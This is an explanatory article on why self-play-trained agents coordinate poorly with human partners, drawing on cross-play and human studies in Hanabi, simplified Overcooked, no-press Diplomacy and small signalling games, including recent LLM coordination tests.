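# Failure of self-play agents to coordinate with human partners

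## Self-play, cooperation and the three test games

Self-play trains a program to play a game by having it play against, or alongside, copies or earlier versions of itself. It requires no records of human play, and it has produced programs that beat the best people at chess, Go and poker. In games that require cooperation, the same method tends to produce programs that do very well with their own copies and much worse with human partners. Two copies of a program can settle on any way of working together that works, and a human partner cannot know which one they settled on. Researchers have studied this failure mainly in three games: the card game Hanabi, a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, and the board game Diplomacy.

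### How self-play learns

Most self-play programs learn by reinforcement learning, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2024) describes as a repeated exchange between a program and its surroundings. The program, or agent, observes the game, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went. Its policy is the rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. Training changes the policy to increase the total expected reward.

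A good move against one player may be a poor move against another, so an agent needs other players to learn a multiplayer game. Self-play uses the agent's own current or past policies as those players, and they improve as the agent does.

Game theory has a vocabulary for where such training can come to rest. A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a given fixed partner or set of players. An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so that no player gains by deviating alone. Write $u_i$ for player $i$'s expected payoff, $\pi_i^*$ for that player's equilibrium strategy and $\pi_{-i}^*$ for everyone else's. The condition is then

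$$u_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*)$$

for every player $i$ and every alternative strategy $\pi_i$. If self-play converges at all, it converges to an equilibrium, as Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out. But many games have more than one equilibrium, and nothing in the training favours the one that people use.

### The guarantee in two-player competition

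In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one side wins the other loses. A minimax strategy makes the player's worst case as good as possible, and in these games every equilibrium consists of minimax strategies. If neither side starts with an advantage, a player who follows such a strategy will not lose in expectation, whatever the opponent does. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) credit this fact for the success of self-play without human data in chess, Go and poker. An agent that plays a minimax strategy in such a game will at least break even in expectation against a human, even one who plays in ways the agent never met in training.

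It also does not matter which equilibrium the training happens to find. Suppose one training run ends at the pair of strategies $(a, b)$ and another at $(a', b')$, where the first player wants to raise the payoff $u$ and the second wants to lower it. Then

$$u(a,b) \ge u(a',b) \ge u(a',b') \ge u(a,b') \ge u(a,b).$$

Each step holds because one of the players cannot gain by leaving an equilibrium. The chain begins and ends with the same payoff, so all four payoffs are equal, and strategy $a$ does as well against an opponent from the other run as against its own training partner. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, give this interchangeability as the reason finding any equilibrium is enough in such games.

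The guarantee applies to exact equilibria, which real programs only approximate. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet it lost to human amateurs. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) later tested three defences and found that none withstood a newly trained attacker. Still, it took an opponent trained for the purpose to find the weakness, which ordinary strong play does not expose.

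The number of players is a harder limit, because it applies even to perfect play. Facebook AI illustrated this with the Lemonade Stand game in its announcement of the poker program Pluribus. Each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Equal spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many equally spaced arrangements. If each player works out a different one and takes a place in it, they probably won't be equally spaced, and someone loses despite playing an exact equilibrium strategy.

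### What shared rewards change

In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward. The chain of inequalities above no longer holds, because the second player now also wants to raise $u$. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) show the consequence with two small game trees in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In both, the agent chooses left or right, and then a human does the same.

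In the competitive tree, the human tries to minimize the agent's payoff. The agent plans for the human's best reply and goes right, where it expects 3. The human errs, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative tree, both want the highest payoff, so the agent goes left, where it expects the human to choose the branch that gives them both 8. The human errs again, and the payoff is 1, the worst outcome in the tree. In both trees the agent wrongly assumed that the human would play optimally. The human's error raised the agent's payoff 4 points above what it expected in the competitive tree, and lowered the team's payoff 7 points below it in the cooperative one. An agent that planned for the worst possible partner would avoid the 1, but it would also give up the chance of getting 8.

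Coordination can also fail without the human mistake that causes the failure in the trees. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes robots that must avoid colliding with each other by swerving left, swerving right or slowing down. Self-play teaches a pair of robots to swerve to the same side, and chance decides which side. Two robots from separate training runs will therefore crash half the time when paired. Each follows a convention, which is one of several workable ways to coordinate and works only if all players use the same one. Replacing a careless partner with a careful one would fix the failure in the cooperative tree, but it would not stop the robots from crashing.

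Language is the extreme case. Bakhtin and colleagues observe that a self-play agent that exchanged free-form messages with its copies would almost certainly not arrive at English, however much computing power it had.

### Measuring the failure

Cross-play is the standard way to detect arbitrary conventions without involving people: researchers pair agents from separate training runs and see whether they can play together. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the definition for two players. Let $J$ be the expected score of a team, and let each training run produce a pair of policies, one for each seat. If one run produces the pair $(a, b)$ and another the pair $(a', b')$, their cross-play score is the average over the two ways of mixing them:

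$$XP = \frac{J(a, b') + J(a', b)}{2}.$$

A method's cross-play score is the average of this over all pairs of different runs, and its self-play score is the average when each run is paired with itself. If the swerving robots earn 1 for passing safely and 0 for a crash, their self-play score is 1 and their expected cross-play score is one half. The gap measures how much of their success depends on choices that a stranger would not share.

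Ideally, independent teams would each write the training method from scratch, but researchers nearly always run one piece of code several times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's chance events. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this shortcut inflates scores. They used the cooperative game Yokai and 11 versions of other-play, a method that trains agents to cope with partners who settle arbitrary choices differently. The versions differed only in implementation details. Agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, so the shortcut is sound for this method in this game.

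Cross-play involves no human behaviour. Researchers can add some with little effort through behavioural cloning, a form of supervised learning in which a program is given situations from recorded human games and learns to predict what the person did. The resulting policy is a simple human model, meaning anything in a system, explicit or learned, that predicts how people act. It can serve as a practice partner in training or as a human proxy, a program trained on human play that stands in for a person in tests. Carroll and colleagues split their recordings in half and cloned a separate model for each role, because testing an agent with its own practice partner would reveal little about how it copes with anyone else.

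Cloned policies are brittle when a game moves beyond the situations in the recordings. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, therefore added a round of self-play for their Hanabi proxies with KL regularisation, a penalty that grows as a policy's action probabilities move away from those of a reference policy. A reference policy that imitates people, as this one does, is usually called an anchor policy. The penalty lets the proxies become steadier without developing habits that no human has.

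### Two kinds of stranger

Zero-shot coordination means playing well with a new partner at first meeting. In Hu and colleagues' strict sense, the partner is another agent trained separately by the same method. They imagine several designers who must each build an agent without consulting one another about the result, and ask which learning rule the designers should all adopt. The designers may agree on the rule but not on names for the actions, so they can't settle on a convention such as "always swerve left". They also have no recordings of how the partner behaves.

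Ad hoc teamwork is the broader task of playing well with any unfamiliar partner, including a human. The partner may not have been designed for the task and may already have settled habits.

The robot example shows that the two aims can require different behaviour. When designers cannot name left or right, the best rule for their robots is to slow down. But a robot sent to work among people who all swerve right should also swerve right, because slowing down would only hold everyone up. A training method that always produced robots that swerve left would earn a perfect cross-play score, yet those robots would crash into every one of these people. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) defend cross-play as an easy screening test because agents that cannot work with other runs of their own method are unlikely to work with humans. That argument supports treating a low score as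 a warning, but it does not show that agents with a high score will work with humans.

Results with human proxies support this. In two-player Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25, Dizdarević and colleagues found that an agent trained by other-play averaged 13.91 with the proxies, compared with 10.16 for plain self-play. Off-belief learning, another zero-shot method, which discourages agents from reading private meanings into each other's moves, averaged 21.04. Both methods aim at the same strict goal and neither uses human data, but only off-belief learning came close to the 22.76 that the proxies themselves achieve. The proxies imitate players from a single website who share a body of written conventions, so even the score of 21.04 shows only how well the agent coordinates with that community, not with people in general.

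### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who can see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5.

On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand. It costs one of the team's eight information tokens, and a discard recovers one. A played card stays on the table if it is the next in its stack; otherwise the team loses the card and one of its three lives. The final score is the number of cards in the stacks, so the maximum is 25, but a team that loses its third life scores zero. (Some earlier research counted the cards played up to that point, as Bard and colleagues note, so older averages are not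 always comparable.)

Bard and colleagues calculate that a Hanabi team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell the players the colour and rank of all 25 cards they need. Good teams therefore use hints to convey more than their literal content. If a teammate points out a single red card with little other reason to mention it, the hint probably means "play this", even though the card's owner does not know its rank. Human beginners draw such inferences in their first game. Hanabi tests whether partners infer the same unstated meaning from the same move, and a misreading can lose the team a life or a card it cannot replace.

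### Simplified Overcooked

In Carroll and colleagues' version, two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery gives both players a reward of 20. Tests run for 400 timesteps, so a score of 200 means ten soups. A cook can only move in four directions, stand still or interact with whatever is in front.

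The difficulty in Overcooked comes from the floor plan. One kitchen is so cramped that the cooks easily collide. Another separates them so that neither can serve a soup alone, and in a third, passing onions across a counter is faster than walking around it. The game tests movement, timing and the division of labour. It hardly tests communication, because both cooks see the whole kitchen. Gessler and colleagues trace most failures between separately trained agents to unfamiliar positions rather than clashing conventions. Scores in Overcooked and Hanabi can therefore fall for different reasons.

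### No-press Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players each command one of the powers on a map of Europe. The map contains 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins outright. In the "no-press" version, players can communicate only through their moves.

All players write their orders at the same time and reveal them together. A unit may hold its position, move, carry another unit across water or support a nearby unit, including a rival's. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) explains that a support often has no effect unless it fits precisely with the other orders given that turn. A player who wants to help a neighbour attack must therefore guess correctly which attack the neighbour has ordered, without being able to ask.

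Many games end in a draw, and the usual scoring then gives player $i$ the share $C_i^2 / \sum_j C_j^2$, where $C_i$ is the number of centres that player holds. Squaring favours the leader. For example, a player with 10 centres, facing six rivals with 4 each, holds 29% of the centres but scores 51%. The seven shares add to 1, so the average score is 1/7, or about 14.3%. An agent that averages 14.3% against six copies of another agent therefore performs as well as they do.

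The fixed total makes Diplomacy a zero-sum game, but the minimax guarantee does not apply with seven players, and winning almost always requires help from an opponent. The game tests whether a player can form and read alliances through moves alone. Self-play without human data reached superhuman strength in a popular two-player variant, France against Austria, which keeps the map and the rules but leaves nobody to ally with.

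## Arbitrary signals in the lever game and Hanabi

Hu and colleagues use a game with ten possible conventions, compared with two for the swerving robots. Two strangers face the same ten levers, and each pulls one without talking to the other. The pair scores 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. No lever stands out, so each stranger can only pull one at random. They match with probability 1/10, for an expected score of 0.1.

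Two agents that train together do far better because they settle on one lever during training and score 1 every time afterwards. Another pair, trained separately, also settles on a lever, but probably a different one. If the two pairs swap partners, the new teams match no more often than strangers who pull at random.

### The lever that pays less

Hu and colleagues then lower the payoff of one lever to 0.9 and leave the other nine at 1. Strangers who choose at random among the nine better levers match with probability 1/9, so their expected payoff is about 0.11. Strangers who both pull the 0.9 lever get 0.9, about eight times as much. They can both identify that lever without a shared label because it is the only one with its payoff.

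Half measures don't work here. Suppose both strangers pull the 0.9 lever with probability $q$ and otherwise choose at random among the other nine. Their expected score is

$$0.9\,q^2 + \frac{(1-q)^2}{9}.$$

The expected payoff is 0.11 at $q=0$, dips slightly below 0.10 near $q=0.11$, and rises to 0.9 at $q=1$. Starting from $q=0$, a small increase in the probability of choosing the safe lever therefore lowers the payoff, and the players get the full 0.9 only when both always choose it.

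Self-play trains a pair of agents to maximise the score they get with each other. Nine levers offer more than 0.9, so the 0.9 lever is the only one these agents would never pull. Hu and colleagues ran the experiment with 30 random seeds. The self-play agents scored 1.0 with their training partners but failed entirely to coordinate with agents from other runs. Agents trained by other-play scored 0.9 with both kinds of partner.

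The 0.9 lever is a good choice only if the partner has also prepared to play with a stranger. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the best response to a population of self-play agents is to pick one of the nine better levers, which will match the partner's choice about one time in nine. Pulling the 0.9 lever would score nothing, because none of those agents choose it.

### How chance picks the convention

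Two levers that both pay 1 are enough to show how training arrives at an arbitrary choice. Let an agent and its copy each pull the left lever with probability $p$. They match if both pull left or both pull right, so their expected score is

$$J(p) = p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

At $p=0.5$ the average score is 0.5, and neither player gains by favouring a side, because the partner is equally likely to pull either lever. If the partner instead pulls left with probability 0.51, pulling left scores 0.51 on average and pulling right scores 0.49. The agent therefore learns to pull left slightly more often. This raises the average score its copy gets from pulling left, so the copy also pulls left more often, and the bias keeps growing.

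Learning programs usually adjust a parameter $\theta$ that determines the probability through $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Gradient ascent, the standard rule, moves the parameter in proportion to the slope of the score:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = 2\,(2p-1)\,p\,(1-p).$$

The slope is zero at $p=0.5$, positive above it and negative below it. With a step size of 1, a policy that starts at $p=0.51$ reaches 0.59 after 10 steps, 0.87 after 20 and 0.96 after 30. A policy that starts at 0.49 mirrors this path and pulls left only 4% of the time after 30 steps. By then, the two policies almost always pull different levers.

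The random seed determines the initial lean by setting the starting parameters and the random outcomes of the practice games. Even a policy that starts at exactly 0.5 won't stay there in practice, because in any finite batch of games one lever will probably have yielded slightly more reward than the other. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, note that random starting parameters and noisy gradient estimates typically lead to many different final policies.

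In this literature, a symmetry is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping the names of the two levers. A pair that always pulls left has broken the symmetry, which is the only way for it to score above 0.5. But each training run breaks the symmetry independently, so more training raises a pair's self-play score from 0.5 towards 1 while the average score between agents from different runs stays at 0.5.

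### Why people can sometimes do better

People facing similar problems often do better than chance. The economist Thomas Schelling asked where and when two people should meet in New York if they could not communicate. According to the American Economic Association, people said they would wait under the clock at Grand Central at noon. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling called such an answer a focal point, a solution that stands out as the natural one although nobody has arranged it.

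Schelling also asked people in three roles to put the letters A, B and C in order, with a prize if all three orders agreed. Three random orders agree once in 36 attempts on average. But 9 of 12 people in one role, 10 of 12 in another and 14 of 16 in the third wrote ABC. Three people drawn at random, one from each role, would all have written ABC about 55% of the time.

Such success depends on everyone having learned the alphabet in the same order. Hu and colleagues observe that focal points typically come from features outside the abstract game. Those features have meaning because the players share a background, which a self-play agent lacks. Its program may number the levers from 0 to 9, but the agent has never encountered those numbers elsewhere or seen another player treat lever 0 as the obvious choice. It has only the payoffs and its history of play with its own copies.

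Language models do have labels, since they learn from human text. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is enough for them to coordinate. In one game, models wrote programs that could coordinate either on a lever worth 1.01 or on one marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, and other models switched between the two. Because both levers are reasonable focal points, the programs often failed to match.

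### From levers to signals

Levers carry no meaning, but the same process can determine what a signal means. Forkel and colleagues use a small game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can also give up 3 points to show Bob the animal, which guarantees a score of 7.

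Self-play can arrive at "on means cat" or "on means dog", and either code scores a perfect 10 when both partners use it. If Alice uses one and Bob the other, every guess is wrong and they score −10. In a large group of agents split evenly between the two codes, random pairs would average 0, well below the 7 points they could get by giving up some points for certainty. A mismatch in the lever game earned nothing, but here the pair loses points because Bob acts confidently on a false belief.

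The result does not depend on neural networks. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) describes an experiment with counterfactual regret minimisation, a method best known from poker programs, in a three-player signalling game called Tiny Hanabi. A signal in this game can come to mean either of two actions. Thirty self-play runs from different random starting points produced incompatible conventions.

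Language models also have trouble with the cat-and-dog game, even though they have words for both animals. Hayler and colleagues used a version in which showing the animal takes 5 points off the score and guarantees a final score of 5. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, reasoned that a light that is on usually means the cat, while GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "on means dog" the natural convention. Pairs of different models scored well below the guaranteed 5 points. Some programs that the models wrote relied on alphabetical order, which puts the cat first in English but the dog first in German, where the words are *Katze* and *Hund*. Newer models are not reliably better. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, showed the animal far less often than GPT-5.2.

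Copies of one model have more in common than different models do, which sometimes helps them coordinate. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies told they were playing with a copy scored above an equilibrium baseline in most two-player games, especially when success meant choosing the same action. But in the cat and dog game, the same information made GPT-5.2 a worse partner. It showed Bob the animal only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise switched the light on, whichever animal it saw.

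### Colour hints in Hanabi

Hanabi players can signal with five colours, and the rules treat all the colours alike. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) counts $5! = 120$ ways to relabel them. Any convention that treats some colours differently from others therefore has equally good versions with the colours swapped.

Bard and colleagues found an agent that used the colour of a hint to tell its partner which card to play. The two-player game has five colours and five cards in each hand, so there are 120 ways to match each colour to a different position. Two training runs that each arrived at one of these codes at random would have a 1 in 120 chance of arriving at the same one. On average, they would agree on the meaning of only one colour.

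Relabelling the colours would not always turn one run's code into another's. Another agent in the same study used colour hints mostly to signal that the partner could discard its fourth card, whereas the first agent used them to name a card to play. After a colour hint, the next move was to discard the fourth card between 37% and 45% of the time, depending on the colour.

Hu and colleagues give an example of how such codes conflict. One agent hints the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card in its hand, but the partner reads the hint as an instruction to play the second card. The team has used an information token without getting rid of the first card, and it loses a life unless the second card happens to be playable.

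Agents trained by self-play have difficulty changing a code once they have settled on it. Bard and colleagues explain that the effect of a hint depends on all the other situations in which a player would give it. If an agent gives one hint a new meaning, it confuses its partner and loses points, even if the new code would be better once both had learned it. Ordinary exploration, which varies one action at a time, therefore tends to reject the change. The agents in these tests also do not learn during a game with a stranger, so they repeat the same misunderstanding until the game ends.

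### Scores with strangers

Bard and colleagues tested how well such codes work with unfamiliar partners. They trained 50 agents separately for the two-player game with an actor-critic method, a standard form of reinforcement learning, and kept the ten best. They added the best agent from a different learning method, called Rainbow, and had every agent play 1,000 games with every other. Each agent averaged 20 points or more when paired with a copy of itself. Mixed teams scored only slightly more than zero overall, and some agents scored essentially zero with every partner but themselves. Results were similar in the four-player game, where one agent joined three copies of another.

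SmartBot, a strong hand-written program that follows fixed rules and assumes its partners follow them too, had similar trouble playing with the actor-critic agents. It kept crashing because the agents made moves that its rules treated as impossible. After simple repairs, the teams finished their games with zero points.

Separate runs of Rainbow, by contrast, produced agents with similar strategies. These agents rarely hinted colours and mostly used rank hints to signal that the partner's newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suspect two causes. Rainbow remembers only the last action, which leaves it fewer possible codes, and it fails so consistently early in training that all its runs may effectively start learning from the same point. The convention therefore sometimes depends on the learning method rather than the seed, and agents from different runs then agree for reasons that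 a person or another program does not share.

Stronger agents also scored poorly with partners they had not trained with. Hu and colleagues retrained the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then among the best self-play methods for Hanabi, using four network designs with three seeds each. They tested every pair of the 12 agents in 10,000 games. SAD agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. Leaving out the worst agent raised the cross-play average only to 3.02. A variant that also learned to predict whether each card was playable, discardable or unknown averaged 17.65 in cross-play. The two versions scored almost the same in self-play, so self-play scores alone would not have revealed this difference. Hu and colleagues think the extra task pushes agents to act on what the hints literally establish.

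Forkel and colleagues found the same gap with a more recent setup. They trained teams of two to five agents with independent PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. In their cross-play games, every player came from a different training run.

| Method | Players | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD (Hu and colleagues) | 2 | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with card prediction (Hu and colleagues) | 2 | 24.09 | 17.65 |
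| Independent PPO (Forkel and colleagues) | 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| Independent PPO (Forkel and colleagues) | 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| Independent PPO (Forkel and colleagues) | 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| Independent PPO (Forkel and colleagues) | 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 |

The SAD tests mixed network designs while the PPO tests varied only the seed, so the two-player rows do not compare the methods fairly. PPO's self-play scores barely change from two players to five, but teams of four or more separately trained agents score almost nothing, probably because each additional player brings another private code. These PPO figures come from a setting that lets policies become nearly certain of their choices early in training. Rewarding randomness more heavily closes almost the whole two-player gap between self-play scores and scores with separately trained partners, so self-play does not always produce this failure.

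### Twenty people and two bots

Hu and colleagues also tested their agents with 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with a self-play bot and one with an other-play bot, without being told how either bot played or had been trained. The order alternated from person to person so that practice would not favour either bot.

Some Hanabi decks are much harder than others, and a few make a perfect score impossible. The researchers therefore used each deck twice, once with each bot and with a different person each time. This gave them 20 direct comparisons between the bots.

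With the self-play bot, people averaged 9.15 points and lost 85% of their games by running out of lives. With the other-play bot, they averaged 15.75 points and lost 45% that way. Both averages had standard errors of about 1.2 points. On the shared decks, the other-play bot's team scored higher 15 times, tied twice and scored lower 3 times. If each bot had been equally likely to win a deck, a result at least this favorable to the other-play bot would occur about 4 times in 1,000. For comparison, Hu and colleagues cite an earlier hand-written program, designed specifically to play well with people, that averaged around 15 points.

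Hu and colleagues calculated these averages under a lenient rule that lets a team keep its points after losing its last life, whereas the published rules give it zero. They thought this more appropriate for partners who had never met. Bard and colleagues note that the choice matters little in self-play but a great deal when strangers play together.

The reported figures imply that the other-play bot would also beat the self-play bot under the published rules, although its lead could be much smaller than 6.6 points. Only 3 of the self-play bot's 20 games would score above zero. Even if all three were perfect, its average could not exceed $75/20 = 3.75$. The other-play bot's 20 games produced 315 points. Nine of those games were lost, and a lost game can contribute at most 24 points, so the nine account for at most 216. The other 11 games must then have produced at least 99 points, which gives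 an average of at least 4.95 over all 20 games with lost games counted as zero.

Hu and colleagues chose the self-play bot from a set of published models for its cross-play score. It averaged 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. (The much lower 2.52 for SAD comes from a group of agents with different network designs.) By the usual test, cross-play, the bot could play with unfamiliar partners, but people still lost 17 of their 20 games with it.

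Clashing conventions may not account for the whole drop from 20.99 to 9.15. The participants were not experts, and Hu and colleagues did not measure how well participants would score with each other. But weak human play can't easily explain why the same people did so much better with the other-play bot. The researchers trained that bot themselves but downloaded the self-play bot, so the two may have differed in more than the use of other-play. They call the results preliminary.

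Agents trained from different seeds can score well together because they share habits, as the Rainbow agents suggest. Even the different implementations of other-play that Wolski and colleagues compared used the same learning method and the same game. A human partner has not been trained by that method and does not have the habits it produces.

Agents can also score well together by avoiding the signals they disagree about. Hu and colleagues trained two separate populations of four agents each, and agents from different populations averaged about 20 points together. The two populations used colour hints very differently, but their agents still played well together because they seldom gave any. The researchers found the agents hard for a person to play with.

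## Rigid routines in Overcooked

Hanabi agents can misread one another because a hint may carry a private meaning. Overcooked leaves little room for that, since both cooks always see the whole kitchen. Self-play agents still do badly there with people, in large part because they have trained only with copies of themselves. They have met only the situations that their own habits produce, and a person soon creates others.

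### What self-play leaves out

The gap in the agent's practice follows from the way it learns. Let $d(s)$ be how often situation $s$ comes up in training, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the score the agent can expect after action $a$ if both players then carry on as usual. With the partner held fixed, methods such as PPO change the policy's parameters $\theta$ roughly in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J \propto \sum_s d(s) \sum_a Q(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

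A situation that never comes up has $d(s)=0$ and adds nothing to the sum. The agent's behavior there comes from what it learned in other situations and may be useless.

The partner also affects $Q$. Fetching a dish is useful if the partner is about to add the last onion, but wastes time if the partner is fetching a dish too. In self-play the partner is a copy of the agent, so the agent learns which actions work well alongside that copy. A person can therefore disrupt a self-play agent by leading it into a state it never encountered in training, or by acting differently than the copy would.

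Gessler and colleagues designed the Button Game, a guessing game in which partners can fail only through lack of practice. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Button $a$ lights bulb $2a$ for a cat and bulb $2a+1$ for a dog, and Bob guesses the animal from the bulb. An even-numbered bulb always means cat, whichever button Alice presses, so the two don't need to agree on a convention. But if Alice settles on button 3 during training, Bob sees only bulbs 6 and 7 and never learns what the others mean. Agents from ten separately trained pairs did well with their own partners but failed when the researchers mixed the pairs. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random guessed correctly with every partner.

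Wider practice of this kind would not help in the cat-and-dog game with a single light. Bob has already seen the light both on and off, but he does not know the stranger's code.

### Five kitchens and a cloned cook

Carroll and colleagues use five kitchens. Cramped Room is a small kitchen where cooks collide, and Forced Coordination separates them. In Counter Circuit, cooks do better by passing onions over the counter. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook has a separate area, with one better placed to fill the pots and the other to deliver soup. Coordination Ring is a narrow loop that both cooks must travel.

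The human data came from pairs of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The researchers dropped games that ended early or had scores below roughly what one person could get alone. That left 12 to 17 games per kitchen, each about 1,200 timesteps long. The researchers trained the clone used for practice on a random half of the games and the proxy used for the tests on the other half.

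Models trained on so few recordings imitate people only crudely. To help the models generalise, the researchers gave them 64 hand-picked facts, such as the direction of the nearest onion, instead of a full description of the kitchen. The models still got stuck sometimes, such as by walking into each other, so a fixed rule made them act at random after three timesteps in one spot. When paired with themselves, most of the models scored about as well as an average person in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, but much lower in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

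Three kinds of agent used no human data. One learned by ordinary self-play with PPO. Another came from population-based training, in which three agents practised with each other, and a modified copy of the best regularly replaced the worst. The third was a "coupled planner", which did not learn. It searched for the best joint plan for both cooks, carried out its own first step, checked what the partner had actually done and planned again.

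The agent that used human data also trained with PPO, but its partner was the clone. In most kitchens this failed at first because the agent never learned to cook and let the clone earn the reward. The researchers therefore started with self-play and gradually replaced the agent's copy of itself with the clone. The Forced Coordination kitchen didn't need this schedule because an agent there earns no reward unless it does its share.

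The trained agents and the clone then played with the proxy. The self-play and population-trained agents did very well with agents like themselves, but with the proxy they had trouble matching even the clone, which can only imitate. PPO trained with the clone scored higher than the clone and the self-play and population-trained agents.

Part of the loss was unavoidable because the proxy is a weaker cook than a self-play agent's copy. To measure that part, Carroll and colleagues trained other PPO agents with the proxy itself. Paired with it, these agents scored lower than two self-play agents do together, which reflects the proxy's limits. But they scored well above self-play agents paired with the proxy, and that gap comes from the self-play agents' failure to coordinate with it. The agents trained with the clone closed part of the gap.

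In one of the two starting arrangements of Asymmetric Advantages, however, the clone-trained agent and the proxy together outscored a pair of self-play agents. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the proxy's job there is hard to learn by reinforcement learning, so a self-play agent does not always find the best way to cook, even with a copy of itself.

Planning took so much computing that the researchers could test it in only two kitchens, in games a quarter of the usual length, and they multiplied the scores by four. Coupled planners did very well together but far worse with the proxy, largely because they expected a partner that never wasted a step, while the proxy moved much more slowly. A planner that knew exactly how the proxy would act did well, but one that used the clone to predict the proxy often did very badly, evidently because it relied completely on a slightly wrong model. All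 the players in these tests chose their moves without randomness, so a pair caught in a loop could stay in it until the game ended.

### Sixty people

In the test with people, 60 Mechanical Turk workers each played all five kitchens with one type of agent: self-play, population-trained or clone-trained. The type of agent significantly affected the score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01), and the clone-trained agent did better than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained one (p < .01). It scored highest in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other two agents in the remaining two. In some kitchens, a person and a clone-trained agent scored more than two people did together.

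The advantage was smaller with people than in simulation. One likely reason is that the clone and the proxy were built by the same method from the same pool of games, so an agent that practised with the clone was better prepared for the proxy than for a real person. The clone was also a poor model of people in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. Finally, the two sets of results come from different agents, because Carroll and colleagues later improved the training settings and reran the simulations but not the study with people.

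The result also depends somewhat on which games count. The researchers removed 41 games after looking through the recordings. Some were broken, and in many others the person hardly tried to cook and mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to find out what would make it fail. With those games included, the clone-trained agent's lead over self-play narrowly misses significance (p = .06), though its lead over population-based training remains significant. The overall effect drops to F(2,250) = 4.10, which gives a p-value of about .018, not the "p < .01" printed in the paper. Leaving out deliberate obstruction is reasonable in a study of cooperation, but it also removes games where people stand in odd places, which are a good source of situations that an agent has never practised.

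### Waiting, blocking and giving way

Carroll and colleagues speculated about what went wrong after watching the games. In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, the self-play agents had learned to use only the top pot, while people use both. An agent would wait for the person to deliver a soup from the top pot while the person was filling the bottom one. The clone-trained agent used either pot, depending on the situation.

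In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population-trained agents usually relied on both players moving around the ring in one direction for each part of the job. People have no fixed direction, so the agent and the person kept colliding until the person gave way. The clone-trained agent was more flexible, and tended to go along with the person's choice of route when it carried onions. When carrying a dish to a finished soup, it kept to the shorter path even if the person was in the way.

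The habits could be as small as a single step. In Cramped Room, a self-play agent holding a soup tried to go right and then down to deliver it. Going down first also works but takes one extra move, and the agent kept trying to go right even when a person was standing in that corner.

People noticed such habits and worked around them, here by keeping out of the corner. The proxy cannot do this, because its behaviour is fixed. Carroll and colleagues think this adaptation helps explain the smaller effect in the human study, because it most raises the scores of self-play agents, whose habits most need working around. If so, a decent team score can hide how the person is doing nearly all of the adjusting. The clone-trained agent has never practised with a partner that adjusts, because the clone's behaviour is also fixed.

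Agents that practice with a clone of a human player can still fail in unfamiliar situations. Gessler and colleagues tested the agents that Carroll's group had put online, including ones trained with human data. Even in Cramped Room, leaving plates on several counters was enough to stop them from making progress, although everything needed for the next soup was still within reach. Some stood in a corner, and others repeatedly picked up an onion and put it down.

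### Is it the human, or just the variety?

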